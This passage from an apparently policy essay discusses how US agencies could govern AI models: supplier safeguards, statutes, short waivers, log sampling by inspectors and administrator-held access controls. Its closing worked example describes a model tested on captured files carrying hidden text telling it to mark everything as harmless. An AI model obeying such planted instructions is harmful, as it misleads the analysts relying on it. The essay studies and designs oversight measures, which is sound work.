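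OpenAI relies on technical safeguards instead. It says it keeps its model on its own cloud, controls access and runs classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses. Tillipman thinks this approach may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it can stop a use before it happens. But nobody has said which contract term takes precedence if the safeguards block something lawful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

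The June memorandum makes that arrangement harder to sustain. Agencies must now ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. On a strict reading, OpenAI could report a forbidden use but not block it.

### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know where their models fail. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where the question was reliability, but less so for surveillance, because knowing how a model works does not qualify a company to decide how far a government may watch its citizens. Competition also undermines supplier limits. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government,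 "We'll do whatever you want."

The government holds that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide. In the White House memorandum, Trump bases public trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. Hegseth had been blunter in February, when he told Anthropic that other vendors would never have "any veto power" over the department. This approach is right in combat, because an officer under fire cannot negotiate with a software company. It works less well for checking models, because the same chain of command writes the rules, interprets them and grants the exceptions.

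Some lawyers see contracts as a solution. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that buyers can turn legal goals into technical requirements before a system is deployed, which a later legal review cannot do. Tillipman replies that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that the parties can change it without public debate. OpenAI amended its surveillance terms within days, after a public backlash, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. The two views can be reconciled by using contracts to set technical requirements, such as the error rate a model must meet, but not to decide whether the government may profile Americans.

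Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer such questions. In October, Allison McManus made a similar appeal in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026), is one attempt to answer them through legislation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* also leaves the decisions to democratic institutions but would keep suppliers' technical safeguards as a backstop.

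Congress should use a statute to require testing, specify who may grant exceptions, and set the consequences for an agency that ignores the results. Without a statute, these rules are easy to undo, as when a single signature ended Biden's framework. The executive can continue to write and update the tests, since Congress is too slow to write one for each new model.

A statute should also distinguish failed tests from disputes over contract terms. Four trade groups warned in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology firms would reconsider selling to the government if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a risk finding. The groups have an obvious interest in the matter, but an agency that drives away suppliers will have fewer substitutes when a model fails.

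### Designs that could make a requirement hold

Officials could start by writing narrower findings that specify the model version, use, test and result, so users know what the danger is and what they may still do. Such findings would be easier to believe than a sweeping label. Section 4713 already allows an agency to limit an exclusion to a single purchase or a class of purchases, as TechNet points out. The main difficulty is that skilled evaluators would have to repeat the work for every new version. A developer might also release a slightly changed model to escape a finding, so the finding should apply to successor models until they pass the test.

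A detailed finding could help an enemy attack the model, so the agency can classify the test method and still tell users which tasks to avoid. In an emergency, the agency could issue a finding based on partial evidence, but that finding would lapse after 30 days unless the tests confirmed it.

End dates on waivers help keep exceptions from becoming permanent. The year allowed in the June memorandum is probably too long for a failed model. In the earlier illustration, growing dependence made a ban ineffective after 16 months. A one-year waiver uses up 12 of those months, and renewing it once goes well past 16. A three-month waiver that requires testing a substitute in the meantime leaves time to switch.

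Short waivers take up staff time and could interrupt an operation if a renewal is late. Officials may also renew them by habit, so each renewal should require a more senior signature, preferably from someone outside the office that wants the model. In urgent cases, a commander could start using the model at once and submit the reasons within 72 hours. Agencies that cannot publish their reasons could give them to the intelligence and armed services committees and publish only the number of waivers. Outsiders could then at least see which agencies reported any.

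Another failure is that leaders and suppliers often do not know what users are doing, and logs would help with this. Claude Gov's risk scores show that a classified system can keep such records. The Senate bill's targeting records and the AI incident reporting programme proposed in a House Armed Services Committee draft would add to them. An inspector general could review a random sample of sessions instead of reading everything. If 1% of sessions break a rule, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation, though the inspector would have to recognise it. Unlike leaks to journalists, a random sample can also be used to estimate how common violations are.

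Besides the expense of storage, logging would create a complete record of what intelligence analysts ask, which would be valuable to a foreign spy. Some staff might also avoid the approved tool if they knew that inspectors could read their prompts. The logs should therefore stay on the classified network, where cleared inspectors can read them but the supplier cannot. The Secretary of Defense can already stop an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operations, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. Logging does not delay anyone, so urgency is a weak objection to it.

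Inspectors achieve little if superiors never punish the violations they find. Congress could prohibit an agency from spending money to operate a model that has failed a required test, unless it has a current waiver. Officials who knowingly violate such a prohibition risk discipline and, in theory, prosecution. The prohibition has to cover operating a model as well as buying one, since the NSA apparently got Mythos free. Congress could attach it to the annual defence spending bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November.

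A spending ban could shut down a useful defensive system over a minor failure, and it would give agencies a reason to choose easy tests. An outside body should therefore set the tests, and the ban should apply only to failures that the body classes as serious. The ban could also cover secret programmes, because Congress already approves classified budgets. In emergencies, the law could allow spending for a few days after the agency notifies the committees in writing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* already holds agency heads accountable for the cybersecurity of national security systems, and a testing rule could hold them accountable in the same way.

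A developer could supply a model only to agencies with a passing result or a valid waiver. Like the export order in June, this would avoid the long chain of offices between a rule and its users. But it would make the developer a gatekeeper, which the June memorandum is meant to prevent, and it would not affect copies already on the government's own network.

A government administrator could control access instead. The memorandum forbids companies and adversaries from holding a shut-off switch, but it does not forbid an agency from holding one. If users reach a model through a shared classified platform, the administrator can give each office a permission that expires with its waiver. One careless or compliant administrator can let everyone in, so a second official should have to approve any override. Commanders will object that access might expire during an attack. The system could meet most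 of that objection by automatically granting a 72-hour emergency extension and reporting it to the inspector general.

### An agency that wants a model that failed its test

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a new model to sort captured computer files and flag the important ones. Some files contain hidden text meant to mislead an AI system, such as an instruction to mark everything as harmless. To pass the required test, the model must follow the hidden text in no more than 1% of 500 such files. It follows the text in 15, or 3%. A model whose true rate was 1% would do this badly only about once in 5,000 tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The numbers here are invented.

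The evaluators issue a finding against using this version of the model to read files from outside sources. Staff may still use it to write software from trusted material. The office that wants the model then asks for a waiver because the only model that passed misses many important files. An official from another agency must decide whether to grant the waiver.

The agency receives 2,000 files a day and believes that one in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, or 180 over 90 days. The failed model would follow the instructions in about 5.4 of them. A model exactly at the 1% limit would do so in 1.8. If analysts check the results and catch 80% of the manipulated ones, about 1.1 go undetected, fewer than the 1.8 that the limit allows for a model working alone. If they catch half, 2.7 go undetected.

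The decision therefore depends on how many manipulated results the analysts catch, which nobody has measured. To meet the 1% limit, they need to catch at least two-thirds. The official grants a 90-day waiver on the condition that the agency secretly mixes known bad results into the analysts' work and suspends the model if they catch too few. The agency must keep testing the analysts for the whole period, because people become less careful when a system is usually right. The model may flag files but may not delete or send them.

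The platform's administrator sets the office's access to expire on day 90. An inspector general samples the logs to see whether staff have started using the model for other work, such as reading emails from informants. The agency may spend money on the model only while the waiver lasts. The public learns that the agency has one waiver, and the congressional committees receive the reasons and the test results.

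If the agency had needed the model during an attack on its networks, its director could have switched it on for 72 hours with the same checks and filed the request afterwards. That would have exposed the agency to about six manipulated files before anyone outside reviewed the decision, and the model would probably not have followed the instructions in any of them. A short emergency exception carries little risk in this case, but it would be much riskier if the model could fire a weapon, since a single error might then be irreversible.

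Near the end of the waiver, the developer delivers a new version, which obeys the hidden text in 6 of 500 files, or 1.2%. That is still above the limit, but a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would do at least that badly about 38% of the time. The office will want to call this a pass and the evaluators may want to call it a failure, so the rule should have settled such cases in advance, for instance by requiring a larger test whenever a result is this close. With 5,000 files, a 1.2% result would be much harder to attribute to chance. The old version's access still expires on day 90, so the office has good reason to finish the larger test in time.
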